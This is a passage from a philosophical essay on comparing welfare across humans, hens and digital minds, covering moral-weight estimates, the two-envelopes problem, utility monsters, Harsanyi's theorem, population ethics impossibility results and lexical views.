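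Black soldier flies have roughly 100,000 neurons, compared with a human's 86 billion, yet they score positively on 12 of 46 proxies. If the proxies have 60% of the weight, those 12 add about 0.16 to a fly's welfare range regardless of its neuron count, before the discount for possible lack of sentience. The published median, which includes that discount, is 0.013. *Someone should commission new moral weights work in the next year* similarly argues that the project largely disregarded neuron counts and that its scoring made tiny weights very unlikely. Rethink Priorities replies that there are many reasons to doubt neuron counts as a proxy for intensity, and that some ways of using them would raise the estimates for invertebrates.

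People can also draw opposite conclusions from the fly's score, depending on their starting probabilities. Someone who already thought flies were fairly likely to feel something will now take them more seriously. The critique suggests starting with a 0.01% chance that flies are sentient and a 20% chance that depression-like behaviour predicts sentience. Given those probabilities, seeing the behaviour in flies should also lower confidence that it predicts sentience. The reply calls 0.01% overconfident. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for going below 1% for the invertebrates it studied, or below 30% for pigs, chickens, carp and salmon. Both sides are updating sensibly, so the score won't settle their disagreement until their starting probabilities are closer.

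Hens are a less extreme case, but option B's lead over option A is still fragile. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism might reduce its animal estimates by about two-thirds. This would lower the hen's median from 0.332 to about 0.11, leaving B just ahead. The organisation also accepts that a discount of 25% to 50% might be reasonable because its literature review found few negative results. That discount alone would also leave B ahead, but both adjustments together lower w to 0.083 or below, and A wins. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* gives a looser limit, that the choice of welfare theory probably changes the human–animal difference by less than a factor of ten, but a factor of four would be enough to reverse the planner's decision.

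*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* identifies four decisions that each favoured animals, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but doesn't claim that any of them was wrong. The shared direction is a reason to suspect bias, but we can't tell from that which estimate to use instead. In *Don’t Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer argues that even if the method gave chickens and humans roughly equal welfare ranges, this alone wouldn't be a good reason to reject its assumptions. He is right that intuitions about hens are weak evidence, but the project can't show that they are mistaken, because it has no independent way to check its own estimates.

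Rethink Priorities still listed the 2023 figures in August 2026. The reply to the critique describes current work on combining very different ways of estimating ranges, which might help with the double counting. In 2025, Rethink Priorities developed a Digital Consciousness Model, an early framework that combines theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. The model could help the planner judge whether v is above zero, but it doesn't estimate how large v is.

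The trait-based method is much less promising for non-biological systems. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* defends the project but warns against simply extending its method to them. Similar behaviour is better evidence of similar feelings when two animals share an evolutionary history and have similar brains, whereas a programmer could make a box show depression-like behaviour. Fischer and Sebo are more hopeful in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, where they call comparisons between humans and AI systems difficult but potentially tractable.

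### Two units, two answers

Suppose the planner thinks w is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1. In human units, a hen is worth 0.505 on average, so option B is worth 50.5 and beats option A's 10. But if she uses hens as the unit instead, a human is worth either 100 hens or 1 hen, which averages 50.5 hens. Option A is then worth 100 × 0.1 × 50.5 = 505 and beats option B's 1,000 × 0.1 = 100.

This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. In the original puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one without looking. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much as yours, which averages 1.25 times as much, so it seems you should switch. But the same reasoning would then justify switching back.

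Brian Tomasik applied the puzzle to animals in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering. His example is a choice between helping one human and helping two elephants, each with a quarter of the human's brain size. If all animals count equally, helping the elephants is twice as good. If moral weight depends on brain size, it is half as good. If the two views are equally likely, whichever choice is used as the unit of value, the other has an expected value of 1.25 units.

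The choice of unit makes no difference if w is known. At 0.01, option A wins in both units, and at 1, option B does. The conflict appears only in the averages, because each calculation holds a different range fixed. The human-unit calculation fixes the human's range and lets the hen's vary. The hen-unit calculation fixes the hen's range, which makes the human's 100 times larger when w is 0.01 than when w is 1, so the 0.01 case dominates the average.

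The planner could also let both vary. Suppose humans and hens both have a range of 1 on some absolute scale if w is 1, but humans have 10 and hens have 0.1 if w is 0.01. With even odds on w, the averages are 5.5 for a human and 0.55 for a hen, and options A and B tie. So to work out which option is better in expectation, she has to know how the absolute ranges change with w as well as the odds on w.

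Hen units fail completely if w might be zero, since a human would then be worth infinitely many hens. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* discusses a version of this problem that the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky raised in 2018. In his example, a chicken's interests are equally likely to count 1% as much as a human's or not at all. In human units, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. In chicken units, humans get so much weight that helping them is better however many chickens there are.

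### Fixing the human unit

Both *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem* and *Solution* would hold the human value fixed. We know from our own experience how bad a migraine feels, so learning the true ratio of human to chicken suffering would change only our view of chickens. *Solution* compares this to finding out that ice is water. Someone who valued water would learn that there was more of it in the world, but would have no reason to value each liter differently. On this view, the planner should use 0.505 and choose option B.

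This works well if she is unsure how hens feel, but less well if she is unsure what matters, such as whether the amount of brain tissue involved in a pain matters over and above how the pain feels, because then the human value could change too. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem* suggests comparing moral theories through judgements they share. If only pleasure has value in one theory, and a second theory counts pleasure for the same reasons but adds personal autonomy, a unit of pleasure can be worth the same in both. The value of autonomy then follows from how much pleasure it is worth giving up for autonomy under the second theory. Theories that share no reasons can't be matched like this, so the planner would need a method that doesn't rely on a common unit, such as giving each theory seats in an imaginary parliament.

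An objection in the comments on *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem* concerns a human and an alien who can save only one of two stranded crew members, one from each species. Suppose moral worth depends only on the number of neurons. The human thinks there is a 50% chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25% chance that they have a tenth as many and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. On average, an alien is then worth 3.025 humans. The alien uses the same odds about humans and concludes that a human is worth 3.025 aliens. Each should therefore save the crew member from the other species, which seems absurd because their situations are the same.

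The defence is that they have different evidence, because each knows only what its own experience is like. I find this hard to reconcile with the example as stated, since introspection doesn't reveal how many neurons one has.

Another commenter imagines someone who has forgotten what any experience is like. She has no reason to favour either species, so she would accept a penny to switch from helping an alien to helping a human. Once she remembers what human experience is like and adopts it as her unit, she would pay two pennies to switch back. If she would do this whatever she remembered, she is certain to lose a penny. The reply is that this would require strange probabilities. Suppose the ranges for humans and aliens could each be only N or N/2, and one was twice the other. Learning that the human range is N would then tell her that the alien range is N/2, so the alien range could no longer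 be equally likely to be half or double the human one.

Assigning probabilities to absolute sizes removes the contradiction, but the planner would first have to say how intense she expected experience to be before she had any, and then whether her own turned out more or less intense than that. One commenter had never seen anyone try this and suspected it doesn't make sense. Without such probabilities, fixing the human unit is a reasonable convention for human decision-makers, but it's hard to defend as the only correct scale for ranking worlds from no particular point of view.

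### Minds that gain far more than humans

A common scale also allows for beings whose welfare outweighs everyone else's. Robert Nozick (1974) described a "utility monster" that gains far more from each sacrifice than others lose by making it. A function that adds up welfare seems to require that everyone be sacrificed to the monster. Derek Parfit replied that nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, which casts doubt on the example. In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2021) answers that moral theory should cover possible cases too, and that people might one day build such a being.

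Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways this could happen, and prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Some of these ways don't require intense feelings. Digital minds might need far fewer resources than humans. The energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also run thousands of times faster than a brain. If the copies in option C lived 1,000 years for every calendar year, and lived time is what counts, option C would be worth 1,000,000v instead of 1,000v, and would beat option A once v was above 0.00001.

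Claims about intensity are more speculative. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers wouldn't face this constraint and could perhaps build minds whose pleasures were at least as intense as the worst human pain.

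The best use of resources might also depend on how welfare scales with the size of a mind. Resources do the most good in huge numbers of tiny minds if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to run it, and in a few giant minds if it grows faster. It would be a surprising coincidence if human-sized minds were the best use of resources.

A single function could still exist in these cases, but its recommendations would be hard to accept, which is a reason to doubt that adding up welfare is the right way to rank worlds. *Humans are utility monsters* argues that people already behave as if humans were the monster. For example, people planning a new dam don't add up the losses to the squirrels in the valley. But they may be wrong to leave those losses out.

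A commenter on that post asks why a monster's enormous utility should affect anyone else's utility function. It shouldn't if "utility" only means a record of the monster's preferences, because multiplying that record by a million changes nothing about the monster. Barta quotes Daniel Hausman's related objection that the monster is impossible because differences in utility are arbitrary. Barta replies that we could build artificial agents whose minds we could inspect, which would let us measure their values. I think this helps only if there is a fact about intensity to find. If nothing in a mind corresponds to the difference between u and 2u, even a complete description of how it works wouldn't tell us which to use.

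### A scale without a top

The planner doesn't know which possible being has the largest welfare range, and there may be no largest range. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that even if a pleasure is so absorbing that it overrides every other concern, a larger mind could contain a greater amount of equally absorbing experience. Each mind could then have a finite range even though a mind with a larger range is always possible.

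A utility function can use human units even if there is no largest welfare range. If the first kind of mind has a range of 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, every kind still has a finite range. But a scale that puts the best possible state of any being at 1 would not work, because there would be no such state.

The planner could bring all the ranges below 1 by replacing each range n with n/(n + 1). This keeps the kinds of mind in the same order but changes their sums. Before the change, a mind with a range of 3 outweighs two humans with ranges of 1 each, by 3 to 2. Afterward, the mind has a range of 0.75 and the humans have 0.5 each, so the two humans outweigh it by 1 to 0.75.

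A single mind whose welfare has no limit poses a different problem. "A tenth of its range" has no meaning because the range is infinite, though the planner could still measure its gains directly in human units. If more resources always made it better off, there would also be no best outcome. Finite resources would remove that problem in practice. Unbounded welfare causes more serious problems when gambles are involved, as a later section explains.

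### Whether there is always an answer

Realists about a common unit think that a hen's pain and a human's pain each have some intensity, and that one is some multiple of the other whether or not anyone can find out what it is. The Moral Weight Project needs something like this view, since it treats traits as evidence of a fact beyond the traits themselves. If realists are right, the correct w exists, and the planner's problem is that they don't know it.

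Others think some of these comparisons have no answer. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem* compares asking how many euros equal 80 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes no sense, with asking whether Nigel Richards is better at Scrabble than Magnus Carlsen is at chess. The second question is easier to understand, but it may not have an answer either. Two temperature scales can be converted because they share fixed points. The project's fixed points are 0 for not existing as a welfare subject and 1 for a human's capacity for welfare. The 1 helps measure hens' welfare only if hen feelings are the kind of thing a human unit can measure.

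There may not even be a single human unit. *Solution* describes someone who thinks an unpleasant feeling is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as a considered preference. Whichever one she uses as the unit, the other has an expected value of 1.25 units, so the two-envelopes problem arises within one person. If the copies in option C have preferences but no feelings, a scale based on human pain can't measure anything about them, and a scale based on human preferences might give a different result for hens than the pain scale does.

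I find realism more plausible for pains in similar animals than for preferences in very different minds. It is hard to believe that there is no fact about whether a broken leg hurts a dog more than a scratch hurts a human. But we might learn everything about both a program's wish for a party and a hen's relief at leaving a cage, and still have no common scale for comparing them.

We can sometimes rank two options without an exact value for w. If only the values from 0.2 to 0.5 were acceptable, and all equally so, option B would still beat option A, because B is better whenever w is above 0.1. If the acceptable values ran from 0.05 to 0.5, A would be better at some of them and B at others.

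## Ranking populations that differ in size and membership

With exact values for w and v, the planner would have a welfare figure for every human, hen and copy, but she would still need a way to rank worlds. So far she has added the figures up. Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument for adding, and it works as long as the same individuals exist whatever she does.

### A fixed list of individuals

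Harsanyi linked attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality in a 1953 paper. His theorem, which Broome (1990) dates to 1955 in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, assumes that each individual ranks gambles in a way that fits expected utility theory, and that society, or in this case the planner, does too. It also assumes the Pareto condition: if two gambles are equally good for every individual, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. Together, these assumptions imply that the overall value of a gamble is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

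A case with one human and one hen shows why. Each has a utility of 1 with a treat and 0 without. In the first gamble, a coin flip determines which of them gets a treat. In the second, it determines whether both do or neither does. Each being has an even chance of a treat in either gamble, so by the Pareto condition the gambles are equally good overall. Since the planner also follows expected utility theory, the average value of "human only" and "hen only" must equal the average value of "both" and "neither". If "neither" has a value of 0, the value of "both" is the sum of the values of "human only" and "hen only". Gambles with other odds extend this to every combination of utilities. If the human's treat has value a to the planner and the hen's has value b, the planner's function is a times the human's utility plus b times the hen's.

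An egalitarian might prefer the second gamble, because it never leaves one being with a treat and the other without. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism With and Without Expected Utility*, treat this kind of indifference to equality as characteristic of Harsanyi's utilitarianism. One way to avoid it is to apply the Pareto condition only to final outcomes and not to gambles. A utility function could then still represent the planner's ranking, but it wouldn't have to be a sum. Broome objects that final outcomes are hard to find. A swim with friends might lead to cramp, and cramp to drowning, so how good the swim is depends on the odds of what follows. He allows that complete possible worlds might qualify, and these are what the planner is ranking.

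Broome also shows that the assumptions can all be true only if all the individuals and society agree on the probability of every event. Real people rarely do, and hens presumably don't assign probabilities to coin tosses. The planner can avoid this problem by replacing each being's preferences with a ranking of what is better for that being, given her own probabilities.

The theorem doesn't determine a and b. A planner can satisfy every assumption with b set at a third of a or at a five-hundredth of a. Broome states the result as an unweighted sum, which is equivalent because the planner can always rescale the hen's function so that its weight is 1.

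### When the list is open

If engineers build a new kind of mind, the planner's weights for humans and hens don't determine a weight for it. Any positive number is consistent with her earlier comparisons, because none of them involved the new mind. She could set the weights one at a time if the list of possible beings were fixed, but because it is open, she needs a rule that assigns a weight to any being based on its description.

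The obvious rule is anonymity, under which a ranking depends on how many beings have each level of welfare but not on which beings they are. Once every being's welfare is on a common scale, anonymity gives them all the same weight, so choosing weights becomes a matter of measuring w and v. A hierarchicalist has to reject anonymity and find another rule.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) show how much of Harsanyi's result holds without expected utility theory. They start with a single ranking of how well off individuals are, which covers comparisons both between individuals and within one life. Their axioms then determine the ranking of whole populations. This result is more general than Harsanyi's, but the planner still has to supply the individual ranking at the start, including whether a hen in a dust bath is better off than a human with a toothache.

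An open list also raises the question of what to do when a choice affects who exists. Harsanyi's theorem compares worlds with the same inhabitants, and it is unclear whether existing can be better for a copy than never existing. *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1984) proposed a family of rules called critical-level generalized utilitarianism. In the simplest version, the planner subtracts a fixed critical level from the lifetime welfare of each being that exists, then adds up the results to get the value of a world. In the generalized form, the planner can transform welfare levels first, for instance to give extra weight to the worst-off. *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1998) extended these rules to uncertain outcomes and used anonymity to determine the weights. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson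 (2003) then developed variable-population versions of Harsanyi's theorem.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) avoids comparing existence with non-existence. In its opening example, Bob is certain to exist, but Ann exists in only one of two states, where her welfare is 1 whatever the planner does. Suppose the states are equally likely. Under the first option, Bob gets 1 if Ann exists and 7 if she doesn't. Under the second, he gets 9 if she does and 1 if she doesn't. The second option gives Bob better prospects and makes no difference to Ann, so it seems better overall.

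Ranking worlds by average welfare gives the opposite answer. The first option has an average of 1 if Ann exists and 7 if she doesn't, for an expected average of 4. The second has averages of 5 and 1, for an expected average of 3. Adding up welfare gives the intuitive answer, with an expected total of 4.5 for the first option and 5.5 for the second. Subtracting a critical level for each existing being doesn't change the order, because the same beings exist in each state under both options.

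### Total, average and critical-level views

A population axiology ranks populations from better to worse, including populations of different sizes. The total view ranks them by the sum of welfare, and the average view by welfare per being. Critical-level views subtract a fixed critical level from each being's welfare and rank populations by the sum of the results. The table starts with ten beings, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, and gives the value of the world on each view after each of four alternative additions. A welfare of 0 is a neutral life, and the critical level is 4.

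| Added to the original ten | Total | Average | Critical level of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Ten beings at 6 | 160 | 8 | 80 |
| Ten beings at 2 | 120 | 6 | 40 |
| One being at −10 | 90 | 8.2 | 46 |

On the total view, adding any life above zero makes the world better. The critical-level view favours adding the beings at 6 but not the beings at 2, although both groups have lives worth living. On the average view, adding nobody is best.

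The last row is awkward for two of the views. The average view ranks adding one miserable being above adding ten beings at 6, and the critical-level view ranks it above adding ten beings at 2. Both views therefore violate what Thomas calls Non-Sadism in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, the condition that adding lives with positive welfare is always at least as good as adding lives with negative welfare.

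The average view has a further problem if nobody has a full list of moral patients. Suppose there are also 1,000 undiscovered beings at welfare 1. When they are included, adding the ten beings at 6 raises the average from about 1.09 to about 1.14, so the addition is now an improvement. The planner would need to know the average welfare of all minds in the universe before she could judge a small local change.

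The total and critical-level views avoid this because they are separable, meaning that the ranking of two worlds doesn't depend on beings whose existence and welfare are the same in both. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, illustrates the appeal of separability with distant aliens and ancient Egyptians, whose welfare shouldn't matter to a choice that doesn't affect them. Separability is nearly a practical necessity when the class of moral patients is open.

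### Four worlds in a cycle

The total view implies that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, enough lives at welfare 3 will have a higher total than ten lives at welfare 100. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved six theorems intended to show that no way of ranking populations can avoid this conclusion, or others like it, without violating some other compelling condition.

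In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) uses these theorems to argue against giving AI systems a single objective function. The simplest theorem Eckersley describes needs only four worlds.

| World | Inhabitants | Total | Average | Critical level of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 960 |
| 2 | 10 at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | 2,010 | 1.99 | −2,030 |
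| 3 | 1,010 at 2 | 2,020 | 2 | −2,020 |
| 4 | 1,010 at 3 | 3,030 | 3 | −1,010 |

Four conditions put these worlds in a circle.

1. World 2 is at least as good as world 1, by Dominance Addition. Making everyone who already exists better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make a world worse.
2. World 3 is at least as good as world 2, by Inequality Aversion. Bringing some beings down from a high level to a low one can be made up for by bringing enough others up to that low level from below it.
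3. World 4 is better than world 3, by Egalitarian Dominance. If two worlds have equally many inhabitants and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
4. World 1 is at least as good as world 4, by the Quality Condition. Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.

A utility function that fits the first three comparisons must assign a higher number to world 4 than to world 1. The fourth comparison rules this out, so no utility function fits all four.

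The numbers 10 and 1,000 are only illustrations. Under the Quality Condition, *some* number of excellent lives is enough, so if ten isn't, world 1 can have a million. Under Inequality Aversion, *some* number of gains makes up for the losses, so if 1,000 isn't enough, worlds 2, 3 and 4 can have more inhabitants. The proof sets the size of world 1 first and then the number of extra lives, so the ranking is circular whatever the right numbers are.

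Most work in population ethics assumes that the ranking is complete, according to Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's *Population ethics with thresholds*, but the theorem doesn't. The theorem also holds with a weaker form of Dominance Addition, which requires only that world 1 isn't better than world 2. If world 1 were at least as good as world 4, world 1 would be better than world 3, and therefore better than world 2, which the weaker form rules out. So an incomplete ranking helps the planner only if it omits a comparison that one of the conditions requires, which means giving up that condition.

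### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view satisfies the first three conditions and fails the fourth. Accepting that failure is a respectable position. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) lists J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg among those who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. The view's great advantage for the planner is that the function exists and has a simple formula.

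But the total view also implies what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has ten people at 100, for a total of 1,000, and another has ten people at −100 plus some number of people at 3. The second world has a higher total once it contains 667 people at 3, so the total view prefers it, even though ten of its people are in agony and the rest have lives barely worth living.

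Giving suffering more weight only raises the number of people the second world needs to rank higher. If negative welfare counts ten times as much, it needs 3,667 people at welfare level 3. No finite weight prevents the result, and an infinite weight would mean that preventing one very bad life matters more than any number of excellent ones.

People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion for reasons other than the total view may still find this stronger version hard to avoid. Thomas sets out Arrhenius's argument for it in three main steps. The first starts with ten excellent lives, improves them slightly and adds a great many lives barely worth living. The second makes ten of the added lives terrible and, in exchange, makes a large number of the others excellent. The third brings everyone except the ten sufferers to a life barely worth living, with enough people gaining to make up for the losses.

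The second step relies on the principle that a small loss to one person matters less than lifting enough others from barely good lives to excellent ones. Each such trade seems acceptable, but enough small losses to the same person turn a life worth living into agony. Anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion but rejects the stronger version has to say which step is wrong.

### Rejecting one of the other conditions

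Egalitarian Dominance is hard to reject, since worlds 3 and 4 have the same number of people and everyone in world 4 is better off. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have instead denied that "better than" is transitive. That would allow all four comparisons to be true, but it would also rule out a utility function.

The average view and the critical-level view in the table both violate Dominance Addition. They rank world 1 far above world 2, although the original ten people are better off in world 2 and the thousand added people have lives worth living. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, notes that earlier results relied on a stronger principle, Mere Addition, which covers adding people without improving anyone else's life. Someone who thinks that extra happy people have no value could reject Mere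 Addition fairly easily. It is harder to claim that a change that benefits all ten existing people makes the world worse because it also adds a thousand people with lives worth living.

Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Thomas warns that this kind of neutrality tends to extend too far. If adding people makes two worlds incomparable, the addition can cancel the reason to improve existing people's lives, as it does between worlds 1 and 2.

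Inequality Aversion looks like the weakest of the four. The move from world 2 to world 3 takes 99 units of welfare from each of ten people and gives one unit to each of a thousand. Thomas (2018) argues in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* that the condition doesn't properly reflect egalitarian intuitions. Someone could care a great deal about equality and still deny that barely noticeable benefits to enough people can make up for losing everything that makes life excellent.

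Arrhenius has a better argument for Inequality Aversion, based on a condition called Non-Elitism. Under this condition, lowering one person by a small step is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level. The ten people at 101 can therefore drop to 100 if enough others rise from 1 to 100. Then everyone at 100 can drop to 99 if enough additional people rise to join them, and so on down to 2.

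Each round makes the top group larger, so more people must rise in the next round to make up for the top group's losses. Even if one person's rise is always enough to make up for another's small drop, the top group doubles 99 times and ends with about 6 × 10³⁰ people. This number is very large, but Inequality Aversion requires only that it be finite. To avoid this result, the planner has to reject one of the small trades or deny that a chain of small steps connects excellent lives with drab ones.

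### Lives that no number of drab lives can match

Someone who denies that there is such a chain can accept lexical superiority, the view that some goods outweigh any amount of certain others. In Thomas's illustration, lives contain two goods, which he calls love and money, and a little love is worth more than any amount of money. Excellent lives contain some love and drab lives contain none. The population with more total love is better, and money matters only when total love is equal.

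Suppose world 1 has ten people, each with one unit of love. World 2 has the same total love and more money, so it is better than world 1. World 3 has no love, so it is worse than world 2. World 4 has more money than world 3 but no love, so it is worse than world 1. The ranking is complete, transitive and separable, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It gives up only Inequality Aversion, although it violates the Archimedean condition, which affects whether real numbers can represent the ranking.

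A more moderate view is that ten excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but a single excellent life isn't. Jensen shows in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion* that this view is inconsistent if value is additive. If some number of drab lives were at least as good as one excellent life, then ten times that number would be at least as good as ten excellent lives. So if no number of drab lives is as good as ten excellent lives, no number is as good as one.

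Lexical views face a difficulty because welfare seems to change gradually. Thomas describes a life with a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one neutral minute, and another with a minute of the same pleasure followed by a hundred neutral years. Shortening the pleasure one millisecond at a time leads from the first life to the second in about three trillion steps. If the first life is better than any number of lives like the second, then at some step a life must be better than any number of lives with one millisecond less pleasure. It is hard to believe that a millisecond makes that much difference.

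*Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2025) argues that Theravāda Buddhists have a reason to deny that small steps connect all levels of welfare, because of the special value of awakening. It concludes that anyone else who denies this needs a good with similarly esoteric properties. *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* is more favourable to lexical views. It accepts that they must either rank some good life above any number of slightly worse lives or leave the ranking radically incomplete, but argues that Archimedean views face a similar dilemma.

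The problem gets worse when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one option guarantees 10,100 people at 3, while a gamble gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of world 1 and otherwise gives world 4, with its 1,010 people at 3. On the love-and-money view, the gamble is better, however small the chance of world 1, because it offers some chance of love.

Thomas uses a case like this against a less strict lexical view that Parfit proposed. Suppose the gamble is worse than the certainty even when world 1 has a 1 in 100 chance. Then the gain from replacing world 4 with world 1 is less than 100 times the gain from adding 9,090 people to world 4. If extra drab lives never lose value, adding 909,000 people to world 4 gains 100 times as much as adding 9,090, so the result is better than world 1, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again. A lexicalist must prefer the gamble however small the chance of world 1,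 deny that extra drab lives keep their value, or reject this way of comparing gains under risk. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of finite fine-grainedness)* extends Arrhenius's theorems to risky prospects in a way that also rules out lexical views.

Thomas also suggests that the boundary between excellent and drab lives might be vague. Wherever the boundary lies, one small trade is wrong, but there might be no particular trade that is definitely the wrong one. That would explain why each trade looks acceptable, just as it seems that removing one hair never makes a man bald. The planner would then have one ranking for each acceptable way of drawing the boundary rather than a single complete ranking.

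### What other kinds of mind add

The four-world cycle would arise even if everyone in it were human and their welfare were on a scale that nobody disputes, because the difficulty comes from allowing the number of beings to vary. Restricting the utility function to humans therefore wouldn't remove the cycle, nor would extending it to hens and programs, since a function that covers every moral patient still has to rank worlds that contain only humans.

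Nonhuman minds make the choice between the replies more urgent. Vast numbers of insects already exist, unlike the vast population of barely good human lives in the thought experiment. If insects have lives slightly worth living, the total view implies that enough of them would be better than any human civilisation. With programs, the same trade-off could become a budgeting decision, because a planner who can cheaply copy a barely contented mind might produce more total welfare that way than by improving anyone's life.

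Lexical views may also seem more plausible between species than among humans. It is easier to believe that no number of contented insect lives could be as valuable as one rich human life than that no number of slightly shorter human lives could be. If the space of possible minds has large gaps, there might be no chain of small steps from insect welfare to human welfare. But such gaps wouldn't help lexical views in worlds that contain only humans, where there would still be a chain of lives, each milliseconds shorter than the last.

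Critical-level views have a special problem with simple minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) lists as an open question which human and non-human lives are above the critical level. Suppose the level is 4 in human units and the best possible life for some small animal is worth 3. Then every such animal makes the world worse by existing, even if it has the best life possible for its kind. The planner could give each species its own critical level, but with an open class she would need a rule that sets the level for kinds nobody has met. She would also have to explain why a life worth 3 makes the world better in one species and worse in another.

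Mixed populations can also contain incomparable welfare levels, which human populations might not. Arrhenius allows that welfare levels may form separate "threads", each completely ordered, with some levels in different threads incomparable. He assumes that every positive level is higher than every negative one, even across threads. If hens and programs belong to different threads, a contented program is better off than a suffering hen, but its welfare may be incomparable with a contented hen's. In that case, Egalitarian Dominance can't rank a world of contented hens against an equally large world of contented programs. The planner could still build the four-world cycle within either thread, provided the thread contains both excellent and barely good lives.

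## Turning the ranking into real numbers

Suppose the planner gives up one of Arrhenius's conditions and ends up with a complete, transitive ranking of worlds. If there are finitely many worlds, a utility function for that ranking must exist. But if the class of moral patients is open, there may be infinitely many worlds, and some complete, transitive rankings of infinitely many worlds have no real-valued utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises a finance textbook for claiming that completeness and transitivity are always enough. The claim is false even when people are choosing amounts of a single good.

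### Placing worlds one at a time

If the planner can number the worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on, a utility function always exists. She can build one by going down the list and giving each world a fraction between 0 and 1.

1. World 1 gets 1/2.
2. If the next world is exactly as good as one she has already placed, it gets the same number.
3. Otherwise she finds its closest neighbours above and below among the worlds already placed, and gives it the number halfway between theirs. If it has no neighbour above she uses 1 instead, and if it has none below she uses 0.

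If world 2 is better than world 1, world 3 falls between them, and world 4 is worse than all three, then world 1 gets 1/2, world 2 gets 3/4, world 3 gets 5/8 and world 4 gets 1/4. Another fraction always lies between any two, so no earlier number ever has to change. The list has no end, but any two worlds on it get their numbers after finitely many steps, and the better one gets the higher number.

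These are ordinal utilities, so it means nothing that world 3 is exactly 1/8 above world 1.

The planner can number the worlds if each has a finite description. Each world does if Yampolskiy is right that minds are programs, and if every world contains finitely many minds whose welfare levels are fractions. So having infinitely many possible minds does not by itself prevent the planner from numbering the worlds.

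Real numbers can represent lexical views here too. Suppose the planner thinks no number of mild insect pleasures outweighs one human life. If H is the number of human lives an option saves and I is the number of insect pleasures it produces, H + I/(I + 1) ranks the options correctly. One life and no pleasures gives 1, while a million pleasures and no lives gives about 0.999999.

### When there are too many levels

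That formula works because human lives come in whole numbers, which leaves room between one number and the next to fit all the insect pleasures. Suppose instead that the planner ranks worlds by total human welfare, which can take any real value, and uses insect pleasures only to break ties. This is called a dictionary ordering, because words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent such an ordering of pairs of real numbers.

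To see why, suppose there were such a function. For each level r of human welfare, compare a world with no insect pleasures and a world with one. The world with the pleasure is better, so it has a higher number, and some fraction lies between the two numbers. Both worlds at any higher level of human welfare are better than both worlds at level r, so their numbers are higher and the fraction between them is different. Every real number r would then have its own fraction. But the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are too many real numbers for that, so the function can't exist.

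The argument needs only one insect and one pleasure. It fails when human welfare comes in whole numbers, because there are then enough fractions to assign a different one to each level of human welfare.

Debreu also found the general condition, which *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) sets out. A complete, transitive ranking has a real-valued utility function if and only if there is a numbered list of outcomes such that, whenever x is better than y, some outcome on the list is no better than x and no worse than y. That outcome may be exactly as good as x or y, because otherwise the condition would exclude the whole numbers, where nothing lies strictly between 1 and 2. The dictionary ordering fails because each level of human welfare needs its own entry, and there are too many levels for a numbered list.

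This probably doesn't matter when outcomes are certain. To matter, it would require the planner to distinguish levels of human welfare that differ by less than anyone could ever detect. If she rounds human welfare to the nearest thousandth, she can add 0.001 × I/(I + 1) for insects and again have a utility function.

### Lexical priority under risk

Once gambles are involved, lexical priority causes trouble even with only three outcomes. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. This means that a 1 in n chance of the aquarium, and otherwise staying home, is better for her than a certain trip to the park, however large n is.

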